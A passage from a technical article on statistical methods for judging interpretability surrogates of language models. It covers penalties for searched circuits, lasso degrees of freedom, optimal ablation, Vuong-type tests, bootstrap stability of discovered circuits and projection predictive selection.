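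The penalty per edge also depends on how the researcher draws the graph. Conmy and colleagues treated each attention head as a single node in their first IOI run and split each head's input into three parts in their second, so one edge in the first graph can correspond to three in the second. Their split graph of GPT-2 Small has 32,923 edges, while Li and Janson count 32,491 because they leave out connections within a head that can't be removed independently. Redrawing the graph changes the number of edges without changing the network or the divergence of a given circuit. The number of independent directions in which a fitted model can move does not depend on notation in this way.

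Li and Janson penalize an edge up to 50% more if it is attached to a component that has few other edges in the circuit, because they prefer circuits that pass through fewer components. This preference is reasonable for readability, but sampling error does not justify it.

### The cost of choosing among many circuits

The date-range circuit has 68 edges out of about 32,000. There are about e⁴⁸³ ways to choose 68 edges from 32,000, so specifying one takes 483 nats, or about 7 per edge. AIC's penalty would be 1 per edge even if each edge counted as a parameter. The larger penalty follows the same logic as the log p term that Basu and colleagues added for searching among p variables. The 483 nats are also a description length, which is discussed in a later section as a reason for preferring simple surrogates.

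When answers are sampled, a penalty based on the number of nats needed to name a circuit can limit the chance that a circuit beats the network by luck. The probability that one circuit, chosen in advance, fits the recorded answers more than t nats better than the network itself is at most e⁻ᵗ. There are e⁴⁸³ circuits with 68 edges, so the probability that any of them does so is at most e⁴⁸³⁻ᵗ. With a penalty of 486 nats, the chance that any 68-edge circuit beats the network by luck is therefore at most 5%.

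However, researchers usually want to compare wrong circuits with each other, and the number of nats needed to name a circuit is a poor estimate of the optimism in that comparison. Suppose 1,000 circuits are each 0.1 nats from the network, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats from prompt to prompt and independent errors. On 50 prompts, the best-looking circuit appears about 0.046 nats closer to the network than it is, or 2.3 nats over the whole sample. On 5,000 prompts, the error falls to 0.0046 nats per prompt but totals 23 nats. Naming one circuit in 1,000 takes 6.9 nats regardless of sample size, so a penalty of that size would overcorrect on 50 prompts and undercorrect on 5,000.

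Real circuits often share most of their edges, so their errors are similar and the optimism is smaller than in this example. ACDC also examines only about one circuit per edge, a tiny fraction of the possible circuits. The number of circuits examined doesn't give a valid penalty either, because the data determine which ones ACDC examines.

In the date-range task, the search found more than noise. All 68 edges it found belonged to a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges, less than 1% of the graph, so a search driven mostly by noise would not have stayed inside it.

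Some searches can find a fit even when there is no mechanism. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of the induction network and searched for subgraphs whose outputs matched the original network's. Every method found a much closer match in the trained network than in the scrambled one. But two of the methods they compared with their own, which remove whole components instead of edges, also reduced the divergence on the scrambled network when they ablated with zeros.

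Testing a circuit on fresh prompts measures the optimism from the search that found it, without requiring a theory of how the search works. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier researchers tested circuits on the same prompts they had used to find them, although Conmy and colleagues used a separate test set for induction. Bhaskar and colleagues instead used separate prompts for finding circuits, validation and testing. For a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, these sets contained 200, 200 and 36,084 prompts, respectively.

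Their method gives each edge a mask between 0 and 1, adjusts the masks by gradient descent, and then rounds each one to on or off. On the 30-template task, its circuit had 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's circuit and matched the network as closely. The search fits a continuous mask value for every edge in the graph, but the finished circuit contains none of these values, so neither zero nor the number of masks would be a sensible choice for d.

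### Why a lasso probe has the right count

Sparse readouts combine a search for units with the fitting of weights, and for some of them statisticians have worked out the cost of both. Their measure is called degrees of freedom. If the outcomes yᵢ have noise of variance σ² and the fitted values are ŷᵢ, then

df = Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) / σ²,

which measures how strongly the fit follows its own data. The squared error on new outcomes at the same inputs exceeds the error on the recorded ones by 2σ² × df on average. On the log-likelihood scale, with σ known, that is an optimism of df nats. Degrees of freedom therefore have the same role as tr(J⁻¹K), but the definition also covers procedures that search.

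Least squares on k variables chosen in advance has k degrees of freedom. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007) point out in *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* that choosing the variable most correlated with the outcome and then fitting its weight uses more than one degree of freedom, even though the final model has one parameter.

The lasso avoids this excess. It minimises squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and the penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Zou and colleagues proved that the lasso's degrees of freedom equal the expected number of non-zero weights. A researcher can therefore use the number of non-zero weights as d in AIC, even though the lasso chose the units from the data. The proof requires linearly independent variables, but *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (2011) extends the approach to any set of variables, including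 a layer with more units than there are prompts.

The reason is easiest to see when the units are uncorrelated. Let z be a unit's least-squares weight, scaled to have a standard error of 1. A best-subset search with a fixed penalty per unit keeps z unchanged if |z| exceeds some threshold t, and otherwise sets it to zero. The lasso moves every weight towards zero by t, stopping at zero.

Charles Stein showed that, with normal noise, the degrees of freedom of a continuous rule equal the average slope of the final weight as a function of z. The lasso's slope is 1 where the final weight is non-zero and 0 elsewhere, so its average slope is the probability of including the unit. The subset rule has the same slopes, but its weight also jumps from 0 to t at the threshold, where a little noise can change the fit a lot. Each jump adds t times the probability density of z at that point to the degrees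 of freedom. The lasso has no jumps because it shrinks the weights it keeps.

*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) derives this formula for best-subset search and calls the extra term search degrees of freedom. With 100 useless variables and t = 1, the search keeps 31.7 variables on average and uses about 80 degrees of freedom, 48 of which come from the search itself. In a simulation with ten correlated variables, subsets averaging just under three variables used about nine degrees of freedom.

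In a network layer, the search has far more units to choose from. If a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated units, all irrelevant, and the search keeps three on average, the formula gives about 40 degrees of freedom, where AIC's count would be 3. A lasso that keeps the same units has only 3 degrees of freedom, but it shrinks every weight by 3.4 standard errors, including those of any relevant units.

Many researchers undo this shrinkage. The methods in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* choose k units and then fit a new regression to them. Tibshirani shows that refitting by least squares after a lasso brings back the extra degrees of freedom that come from searching. If the variables are uncorrelated, the refitted lasso has exactly as many of these as best-subset search that keeps the same average number of variables. In his simulations with correlated variables, the refitted lasso usually had fewer,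 but not always.

The number of extra degrees of freedom used by the search also depends on the true effects. In another of Tibshirani's examples, 10 of 100 variables have effects of eight standard errors and the rest have none. When the search keeps ten variables, it finds the same ten almost every time and uses practically no extra degrees of freedom. When it keeps five on average, it uses more than 30, because many sets of five fit about equally well. A penalty based only on the number of variables kept can't be right for both cases.

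### Ties can make the cost unlimited

Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, give an example in which choosing one of two variables uses more than 5,000 degrees of freedom. Two outcomes each have a true mean of A and noise of variance 1. The model can estimate only one mean, so it keeps the larger outcome and sets the other estimate to zero. When A is large, a tiny difference in noise decides whether the fitted pair is about (A, 0) or (0, A). The degrees of freedom are about 0.56 × A, and simulations with A = 10,000 gave about 5,630.

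The earlier example with two units, u and v, had the same kind of tie. The two readouts' log-likelihoods differed by about 0.44√n nats after n answers. Selecting the higher score after 10,000 answers inflates it by about 17 nats on average, even though each readout uses only one unit. The readouts are equally close, so the selection does no harm, but it makes the winner look closer than it is. The error is 0.0017 nats per answer and shrinks as n grows, so it matters mainly in small samples.

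Janson and colleagues prove that degrees of freedom can grow without limit for least-squares fitting whenever the set of allowed fits is non-convex, meaning that a weighted average of two allowed fits may not be allowed. Circuits with at most 50 edges form such a set, and so do readouts from at most three units, since averaging two of these readouts can give a readout from six units.

Penalizing each variable is safer than fixing the number of variables. *Excess Optimism* (2016) proves that best-subset search from p variables with a fixed penalty per variable uses at most 3.29p degrees of freedom. In the example with two outcomes, such a search would keep both means once A was large, so the tie would disappear. The limit is loose for most purposes, but in Tibshirani's example with 100 strong variables, the degrees of freedom exceed 300. The proof covers linear regression, so it doesn't limit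 ACDC's degrees of freedom, although ACDC also penalizes each part.

These results assume squared error, normal noise and fixed inputs, whereas most probes use logistic regression. They also treat the penalty per part or the lasso's penalty as fixed, so tuning it on the same data adds more optimism. Zou and colleagues tune the lasso's penalty with AIC and BIC. On medical data with 64 candidate variables, a criterion equivalent to AIC kept 15 and BIC kept 11. The formulas also don't apply to full output distributions, where the only noise comes from drawing the prompts.

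### Optimal ablation brings fitted parameters back

A circuit can also have fitted parameters, depending on the ablation method. Zero ablation has none, and neither does replacing activations with their values on another prompt. Mean ablation uses estimated averages, but these are not chosen to improve the fit. Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces each ablated component's output with a constant that minimises the divergence from the full network. They find it by gradient descent, starting from the component's average output.

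"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" aims to separate two effects of ablation. Removing a component deletes information, but the replacement value may also supply false information, which the paper calls spoofing. Suppose a network has two possible inputs and answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other with certainty, relying on a single component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the network could do no better than give each answer with probability 0.5, for a divergence of 0.69 nats. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the network gives the wrong answer with certainty and the divergence is infinite.

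For the typical single component of GPT-2 Small on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. For circuits with 1,000 edges, the lowest divergence with optimal ablation was 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with values from randomly drawn prompts. These gaps show how much spoofing can add to the measured loss, but optimal ablation was certain to give the lower loss, because no replacement that ignores the prompt can do better on average than the best constant.

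Comparing optimal ablation with counterfactual ablation is a better test. Counterfactual ablation takes replacement values from a matched prompt in which only the names differ, so they still carry information about the rest of the sentence. Optimal ablation gave a 32% lower divergence even without that information.

Hand-made circuits also look better under optimal ablation. On IOI, the best circuit of the same size had a divergence 29% lower than the hand-made one under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges beat the hand-made one by 84–85%. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, since careful manual work had probably found the important components. They also warn that the fitted constants may activate mechanisms the network does not normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste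 capacity.

The constants count as parameters in AIC's sense. Li and Janson fit one constant per component and use it for all of that component's ablated edges, partly because a separate constant for each edge might give the circuit extra computing capacity. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads with 64-number outputs and 12 MLP layers with 768-number outputs, so the constants contain 18,432 fitted numbers in total.

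Counting these constants would not favour small circuits. A component needs a constant if the circuit omits any of its outgoing edges, so a 100-edge circuit and a 1,000-edge circuit need nearly the same number of constants. If anything, the smaller circuit needs more, and the full network needs none.

### When J has no inverse

The right penalty for these constants is probably far below 18,432 nats, because many of them hardly affect the output. If no remaining part of the circuit responds to a component's output in some direction, changing the constant in that direction has no effect. J then has a zero eigenvalue and can't be inverted. The gradient is also zero in that direction, so a researcher can drop the direction and compute the trace from the others.

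The same repair works for ReLU hidden units, which are common in small neural networks used as surrogates. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Doubling the weights into the unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the surrogate's outputs the same. Each ReLU unit therefore adds one flat direction, which the researcher can remove by fixing the scale of the unit's incoming weights.

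Other flat directions can't be fixed this way. Suppose a hidden unit contributes a × tanh(bx) to a surrogate's output, where tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve. If the best surrogate doesn't need this unit, then either a = 0 and b can have any value, or b = 0 and a can have any value. The best parameters therefore form two crossing lines instead of a single point θ*. Near the crossing, the log-loss is not approximately quadratic, so the expansion behind AIC and TIC fails for such models, which statisticians call singular.

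In a singular model, maximum likelihood can overfit by more than the parameter count suggests. Even though the unit is useless, maximum likelihood can still set b to the value whose curve best follows the noise. This is a continuous version of searching a layer for the unit that happens to fit best.

Sumio Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), from 2010, avoids choosing a single b. It starts from the posterior, the probability distribution over parameters given a prior and the recorded answers, and averages the surrogate's predictions over it. The criterion is

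WAIC = −2 Σ log [posterior average of q(yᵢ|xᵢ)] + 2V,

where V adds up, over the recorded answers, the posterior variance of log q(yᵢ|xᵢ). If plausible parameter values disagree about an answer's log-probability, that answer adds to the penalty. Directions that do not change the outputs add nothing.

When J has an inverse and the sample is large, V is approximately TIC's penalty. The posterior then has variance about J⁻¹/n, so the log-probability of an answer with gradient gᵢ has posterior variance about gᵢᵀJ⁻¹gᵢ/n. These are the same terms as in leave-one-out cross-validation, and they add up to tr(J⁻¹K). In the earlier bell-curve example with a true variance of 4 and 100 measurements, V averages 3.97 under a flat prior, close to the correct penalty of 4.

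Watanabe's theory applies even when the family does not contain the truth, but it requires all of the closest members to give the same output distribution, so it does not cover ties like the one between u and v. The researcher also has to sample from the posterior, which is harder than running the network on fresh prompts.

WAIC scores the average prediction of many parameter settings, not the prediction of one fitted surrogate. A single circuit chosen in advance has no parameters to average over, so V is zero, which agrees with the earlier argument. A researcher could put a prior on all possible circuits and average over those that fit, and V would then reflect how much their predictions differ. But WAIC would then be scoring a weighted mixture of circuits, which is much harder to interpret than any one of them.

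## How many inputs does it take to tell two surrogates apart?

A researcher with no usable penalty for a circuit can still run two circuits on fresh prompts and see which comes closer to the network. The result depends partly on which prompts are drawn, so the comparison needs a standard error.

For each held-out input, the researcher computes the KL divergence from the network to each surrogate and subtracts one from the other. The mean of these differences estimates how much closer one surrogate is to the network, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. Suppose the mean difference is 0.002 nats and the standard deviation is 0.05. With 2,500 inputs, the standard error is 0.05/50 = 0.001, so the difference is two standard errors from zero. If the mean difference were half as large, it would take four times as many inputs to put it two standard errors from zero.

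A comparison planned with 2,500 inputs would be too small, because if the true difference is 0.002 nats, the estimate will be below two standard errors about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, we need about 4,900 inputs.

The researcher must test both surrogates on the same prompts, because some prompts are hard for almost any small surrogate, and subtracting one surrogate's divergence from the other's on each prompt cancels this shared difficulty. If the researcher uses separate samples instead, and each surrogate's divergence has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across prompts, each sample needs about 180,000 prompts for the difference in mean divergence to reach two standard errors.

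Recording one sampled answer per prompt, instead of the network's probabilities, also raises the number of inputs needed. Suppose the network is close to undecided between "yes" and "no", and the surrogates' log-odds typically differ by 0.4. Sampling then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats per input, which raises the number needed from 2,500 to about 42,500.

The standard error can mislead when a few inputs account for most of the difference. If one surrogate is worse by 20 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and equally good on the rest, the average difference is again 0.002 nats. But 78% of samples of 2,500 prompts contain no such prompt, and in those samples the measured difference and its standard error are both zero.

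### Vuong's test

*Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses* (Vuong, 1989) develops a similar comparison for models scored on the data used to fit them. The null hypothesis is that the best members of two families are equally close to the truth in KL divergence, and both families may be wrong. For two families with no member in common, the test statistic is the difference in maximised log-likelihood divided by its standard error, estimated from the spread of the individual log-likelihood ratios. In large samples, the statistic follows a standard normal distribution if the null hypothesis is true.

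Vuong's test is useful for ties like the one between the readouts from units u and v. After 10,000 answers, their log-likelihoods typically differ by 44 nats, and BIC selects whichever readout has the higher one. Vuong's statistic divides the difference by a standard error of about 44 nats, so its absolute value is usually below 2, and the researcher learns that the data do not separate the two readouts.

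When one family is nested in another and the larger is no closer to the network, the two normally share their best member, so their maximised log-likelihoods differ only through overfitting. Vuong showed that twice this difference follows a weighted sum of chi-square variables. With one extra parameter, the weight is K/J. The standard likelihood-ratio test assumes a weight of 1. In the bell-curve example K/J is 4, so the test at the 5% level finds a non-existent effect in about 33% of samples.

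Families can also overlap without being nested. For example, readouts from units 1 and 2 overlap with readouts from units 2 and 3. The best members of two such families may coincide, so Vuong proposed testing that first. *Testing non-nested structural equation models* (2014) describes the two steps. The first statistic tests whether the models are distinguishable, using the variability of the case-by-case likelihood ratios, and the second tests which fits better.

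*A Nondegenerate Vuong Test* (Shi, 2014) found that both versions reject too often. One simulation compared a regression on 15 predictors with a regression on one, using 1,000 observations and a true distribution equally far from both models. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the one-step version rejected in 32% of samples when the models' best members coincided and in 15% when they differed slightly. The two-step version, which adds the preliminary test, also rejected in 15% of samples in the second case. Overfitting with the 14 extra coefficients raises the larger model's log-likelihood by about 7 nats, which exceeds the sampling noise of about 5.6 nats between the two best members.

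Shi's test corrects this bias, adjusts the variance and simulates the critical values. *A nondegenerate Vuong test and post selection confidence intervals for semi/nonparametric models* (Liao and Shi, 2020) extends the approach to more flexible models, with one procedure for nested, overlapping and separate families. *Statistical Tests for Comparing Possibly Misspecified and Nonnested Models* (Golden, 2000) adapts Vuong's method to most selection criteria, so a researcher could also test whether a difference in AIC or TIC is larger than chance would produce.

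Comparing the surrogates on held-out inputs avoids most of these complications. Overfitting cannot favour the larger surrogate on inputs that neither was fitted to, so the same calculation applies to nested and non-nested pairs. It compares the two fitted surrogates rather than the best members of their families, which is usually the comparison a researcher needs when choosing one to use.

*J- and MJ-Type Tests for Non-Nested Parametric Survival Models* (2026) points out that Vuong's test compares only two models and cannot detect that all the candidates are wrong. The second limitation matters little here, because a researcher who can read the network's probabilities can calculate each surrogate's KL divergence from it in nats.

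### More than two candidates

When there are many candidates, some will look better by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. If a researcher compares 1,000 circuits with one reference circuit at an overall level of 5%, each comparison must be significant at the 0.005% level, which requires a difference of 4.1 standard errors instead of 2. Detecting a difference of 0.002 nats with a standard deviation of 0.05 then takes about 10,300 inputs. Comparing all 1,000 circuits with one another involves 499,500 pairs but takes only about 17,700 inputs, because the required number of standard errors grows very slowly with the number of comparisons.

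The correction is conservative when circuits share most of their edges and make similar errors. When queries take little compute, it is simpler to pick two circuits using one set of prompts and compare them on another. This leaves only one comparison, which needs no correction for the earlier search.

A search such as ACDC makes thousands of smaller comparisons, one for each edge. If the change in divergence from removing an edge has a standard deviation of 0.05 nats across prompts, its average over 50 prompts has a standard error of 0.007 nats. This is larger than the lower of the two thresholds in the IOI runs, 0.004 nats, so many decisions near that threshold would depend on the choice of prompts.

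### How much a circuit depends on its sample

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change when the data or settings change. They tested IOI, subject-verb agreement and the date-range task (Greater-Than) on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. They found circuits with edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants, which use gradients to estimate how much the output would change if an edge carried its value from a corrupted prompt. These methods score each edge by averaging its estimates over the prompts, then keep the high-scoring edges.

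Even exact scores, computed by replacing the activations, varied from prompt to prompt. Their standard deviation was often about half the mean in GPT-2 Small, and that of EAP's approximate scores often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this error. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, 100 prompts give its score to within about 10%. The sample matters most for edges near the cut-off, where many have similar scores and a small error changes which ones the circuit includes.

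To measure this, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples from the original prompts, with replacement, and ran the whole search on each. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The table gives the average index for each combination they report.

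| Task | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Greater-Than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

They tentatively suggest an average of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight combinations reaches it, and for that combination every sample produced the same circuit.

Circuits from newly generated datasets agreed better than those from bootstrap samples, with an average index of 0.79, and circuits from paraphrased prompts averaged 0.80. The gap is surprising, because resampling a dataset should disturb an average about as much as drawing a new dataset of the same size. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, bootstrap circuits also gave a different answer from the network on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Ordinary sampling noise probably doesn't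 fully explain the low bootstrap figures, so 0.79 may be the better guide to how much a circuit depends on its sample.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. For the instruction-trained Llama on Greater-Than, one variant of EAP produced a 10-edge circuit that shared about three edges with the 28-edge circuit Méloux and colleagues used as a reference. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, and circuits of those sizes could not have scored above 0.36. Both disagreed with the network on about 20% of prompts, so neither was preferable on output error. On IOI, the lowest index was 0.071, but the circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the network on at least 69% of prompts. Low overlap among such poor surrogates is weak evidence of how much good ones would differ.

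The searches were still far from random. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for GPT-2 Small on Greater-Than, 330 circuits together used only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges, but fewer than ten of these edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also finds more agreement than expected by chance in GPT-2 Small on one task. Its instability measure is 0.27 for discovered circuits and 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

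### Keeping only the stable edges

One response is to run the search many times and keep the edges that recur. *CIRCUS* (2026) records how often each edge appears across a range of settings and sorts edges into core, contingent and noise. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies a similar rule to image classifiers. It repeats the search on 1,000 randomly reduced versions of the data and keeps a component only if its probability of inclusion passes a threshold. Across 40 random seeds and 100 image classes, the resulting circuits were highly stable. But stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a procedure that ignored the data and always returned the same circuit would be perfectly stable.

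Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tested whether stable edges make better circuits. The shared task was a competition based on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery. They drew ten bootstrap samples and found that the scores of 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on IOI changed sign between samples, as did 6.5% in the language model Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. They then built a confidence interval for each edge's score and kept only the edges whose interval lay entirely beyond a threshold.

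Bootstrapping affected the benchmark's two scores differently. The first score rewards circuits for performing the task well, even better than the network does. On the validation data, bootstrapping improved this score in all six combinations of network and task. The second measures how far the circuit's performance is from the network's, which is closer to output fidelity. Bootstrapping made this score worse in four of the six combinations. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, the distance rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used bootstrapping only in their entry for the first score. That entry combined it with a better way of assembling edges and beat the baseline in four of six test cases.

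An edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others has an unstable average, but a faithful surrogate may need it to reproduce the network's behaviour on both. The filter is also weaker than its nominal 95% level. The spread of an edge's score across bootstrap samples already estimates the standard error, but the filter's formula divides it by √10, which makes the interval about three times too narrow. Drawing more bootstrap samples would narrow it further.

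### The ablation changes the score

Testing on more prompts cannot settle a disagreement about how to run the circuit. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation, including whether to replace whole components or single edges, what values to insert, and at which positions in the text to insert them. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

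Miller and colleagues' main case is the hand-made IOI circuit. Its discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the network's logit difference, the gap between the network's scores for the right name and the wrong one. They described the circuit as a set of edges but ablated whole attention heads outside it. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit instead, the figure rose to nearly 150%, so the gap was larger in the isolated circuit than in the full network.

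The 87% also depended on a small sample. The circuit's discoverers replaced activations with averages over other prompts, and Miller and colleagues could reproduce the figure only by averaging over about four prompts. The score rose as they used more. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over a few prompts still reflects the particular names in them and biases the circuit towards particular wrong answers. These averages are part of the surrogate, so testing it on more held-out prompts would not remove the error.

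The score also depends on how it is averaged over prompts. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the network's gives 98%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts that scored above 10,000% on IOI. When the network's own effect on a prompt is small, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes high unfaithfulness to the metric rather than to a major defect in the circuit. A paired difference in KL divergence avoids the problem because it doesn't divide by the network's effect.

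How reliably KL divergence picks the better circuit still depends on the ablation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size found by the same method. In most cases, it judged a circuit by how often its answer matched the network's on held-out prompts, with ablated activations taken from other prompts. When KL divergence was measured with that kind of ablation, it favoured the worse circuit in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. Measuring KL divergence with mean ablation instead raised the rate from 24% to 46% for one variant of EAP. Zero ablation raised it from 8% to 52%, about chance, for ACDC on a benchmark of networks with known circuits.

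Some disagreement is expected because the other measure counts only the answer. But the choice of ablation explains the increases, so a precise estimate of a circuit's divergence under one kind of ablation may not predict how the circuit behaves under another.

### Testing one circuit at a time

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests for whether a single circuit has the properties researchers usually claim for it. Their three strictest tests work as follows:

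- Equivalence asks whether the circuit and the network are about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. The test tolerates a win rate between 40% and 60%.
- Independence asks whether the rest of the network, run without the circuit, has scores unrelated to the full network's. If they are related, the circuit has left out something relevant to the task.
- Minimality asks whether every edge matters. The researchers add random paths to the circuit, measure the effect of removing an edge from them, and look for edges in the original circuit whose removal matters no more than that. They apply the Bonferroni correction because they test many edges.

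They applied the tests to two circuits built into small networks by design and four that earlier researchers had discovered.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing the equivalence test is weak evidence against a surrogate that nobody expected to be exact. The test also counts how often the circuit outscores the network but ignores by how much. A circuit that scores 0.001 lower than the network on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show a violation, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge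 that they did not measure how often these two tests miss a real violation.

The minimality result is more informative. Removing about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the Greater-Than circuit had little effect on faithfulness, so a researcher choosing by closeness and size would prefer the reduced circuits.

The circuits did much better in comparisons with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the network.

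But the amount of damage is a poor measure of a circuit's quality. When the replacement activations came from a matched prompt, replacing the whole network's activations did less damage on IOI and Greater-Than than replacing only the circuit's. One likely reason is that replacing everything produces a coherent answer to the matched prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation.

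## If it is not closer to the network, why prefer the simpler surrogate?

Testing two surrogates on fresh prompts can show which is closer to the network, and with enough data the closer one will usually be the larger. Someone who prefers a smaller one, such as a three-unit readout or a 40-edge circuit, needs a reason other than closeness. Researchers have argued that simpler models predict better, that a small loss of accuracy is acceptable, that shorter descriptions make better explanations, and that people cannot follow long ones.

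### Better predictions

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used AIC to explain why scientists are right to prefer simple theories. A theory with many adjustable constants overfits past measurements, so it may predict new ones badly. On this account, scientists can prefer simple theories as a means to accurate prediction, without believing that nature is simple.

By Forster and Sober's argument, simplicity has value only when it improves prediction. Their case for a small readout weakens as queries accumulate, because AIC's penalty per answer shrinks. Their argument gives no reason to prefer fewer edges in a circuit that someone drew before running any prompts, because nobody fitted the circuit to data.

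A scientist usually cannot use the true process to make predictions, whereas a researcher who only wants to know what a network will output can run the network. The argument still applies when queries take a lot of time or compute, as with an agent that takes hours per run. It does not explain why anyone would want a small surrogate of a network that is easy to query.

### Close enough to a reference model

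Some Bayesian statisticians select small models for other reasons, using a method called projection predictive selection. It starts from a large model that predicts well, called the reference model, and looks for a small one that gives nearly the same predictions. In *Advances in projection predictive inference*, McLatchie, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023) recommend selection to reduce the number of measurements needed in future, to make predictions robust to unrepresentative data, and to learn how the predictors are related. They do not regard it as a remedy for overfitting, because sensible priors in the large model already deal with that.

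The procedure has four steps:

1. Build the reference model and check that it predicts well.
2. Start from a submodel with no variables. Try adding each variable in turn, set the submodel's parameters to minimise the KL divergence from the reference model's predictions, and keep the variable that lowers it most. Repeat to get a series of larger and larger submodels.
3. Estimate how well each submodel predicts new data, usually by cross-validation. If a small submodel appears to beat the reference model clearly, the search has probably overfitted, and the search itself must go inside the cross-validation.
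4. Select the smallest submodel that predicts about as well as the reference model.

*Projective Inference in High-dimensional Problems* (Piironen, Paasiniemi and Vehtari, 2018) points out that a neural network can serve as the reference model. A researcher who wants to explain that network, including its errors, can then skip the first step, building a reference model. For a logistic readout, the second step, projecting the reference model onto a smaller one, is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit with the network's probabilities in place of recorded answers. Adding units one at a time until all 4,096 in a layer are included would take about 8.4 million fits, but stopping at ten units takes about 41,000.

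McLatchie and colleagues suggest running a lasso first when there are more than about 40 variables, to get a rough upper limit on the submodel's size. Piironen and colleagues use the lasso only to order the variables, then refit the weights without its penalty. Tibshirani showed that refitting after a lasso normally brings back the optimism from searching. Piironen and colleagues argue that this danger is much smaller here because the submodel is fitted to the reference model's predictions rather than to the noisy data.

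### Two measurements instead of seven

Pavone, Piironen and colleagues (2020), in *Using reference models in variable selection*, compared this method with stepwise regression, which removed variables one at a time according to AIC. Both methods were used to predict body fat in 251 people from 13 measurements, such as weight and waist size. The researchers then added irrelevant variables to bring the total to 100. The errors in the table are root mean squared errors from cross-validation.

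| Variables available | Method | Variables selected | Irrelevant ones selected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Projection | 2 | – | 4.5 |
| 13 | Stepwise AIC | 7 | – | 4.5 |
| 100 | Projection | 2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | Stepwise AIC | 23 | 15 | 5.1 |

The reference model's error was 4.4 with the original variables and 4.5 with the irrelevant ones added, so projection lost almost no accuracy by keeping two variables. Projection's selections were also more stable. Across 100 bootstrap samples of the original data, its five most frequent selections made up 76% of the results, compared with 14% for stepwise AIC.

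Projection also uses Bayesian priors and a different search, but a second experiment isolates the effect of the target being fitted. Pavone and colleagues had the stepwise method fit a reference model's predictions instead of the measured body fat. On bootstrap samples with 100 variables, its average error fell from 6.9 to 4.7, and the number of irrelevant variables in its model fell from 48 to 25. Removing noise from the target greatly improved the predictions but still left a large model. Using a network's full output distributions removes sampling noise in much the same way, and it probably won't produce small surrogates either unless the researcher also accepts some loss of accuracy.

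A small, accurate submodel can leave out variables that matter. In the body-fat data, projection always selected the abdomen measurement, but the only other variable selected was weight in 39% of samples, wrist in 10% and height in another 10%. The measurements are correlated, so one can substitute for another. This is useful for predicting body fat from few measurements, but it would mislead a reader who assumes that the selected units of a network are the ones the network relies on. When Pavone and colleagues adapted projection to find every relevant variable, methods designed for that purpose did better.

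One partial remedy is to report the substitutes. McLatchie and colleagues measure how similar the predictions from any two variables are and draw a tree that groups the interchangeable ones. In a simulation with 100 variables in correlated blocks of five, the tree recovered the blocks. A researcher could do the same for the units of a layer.

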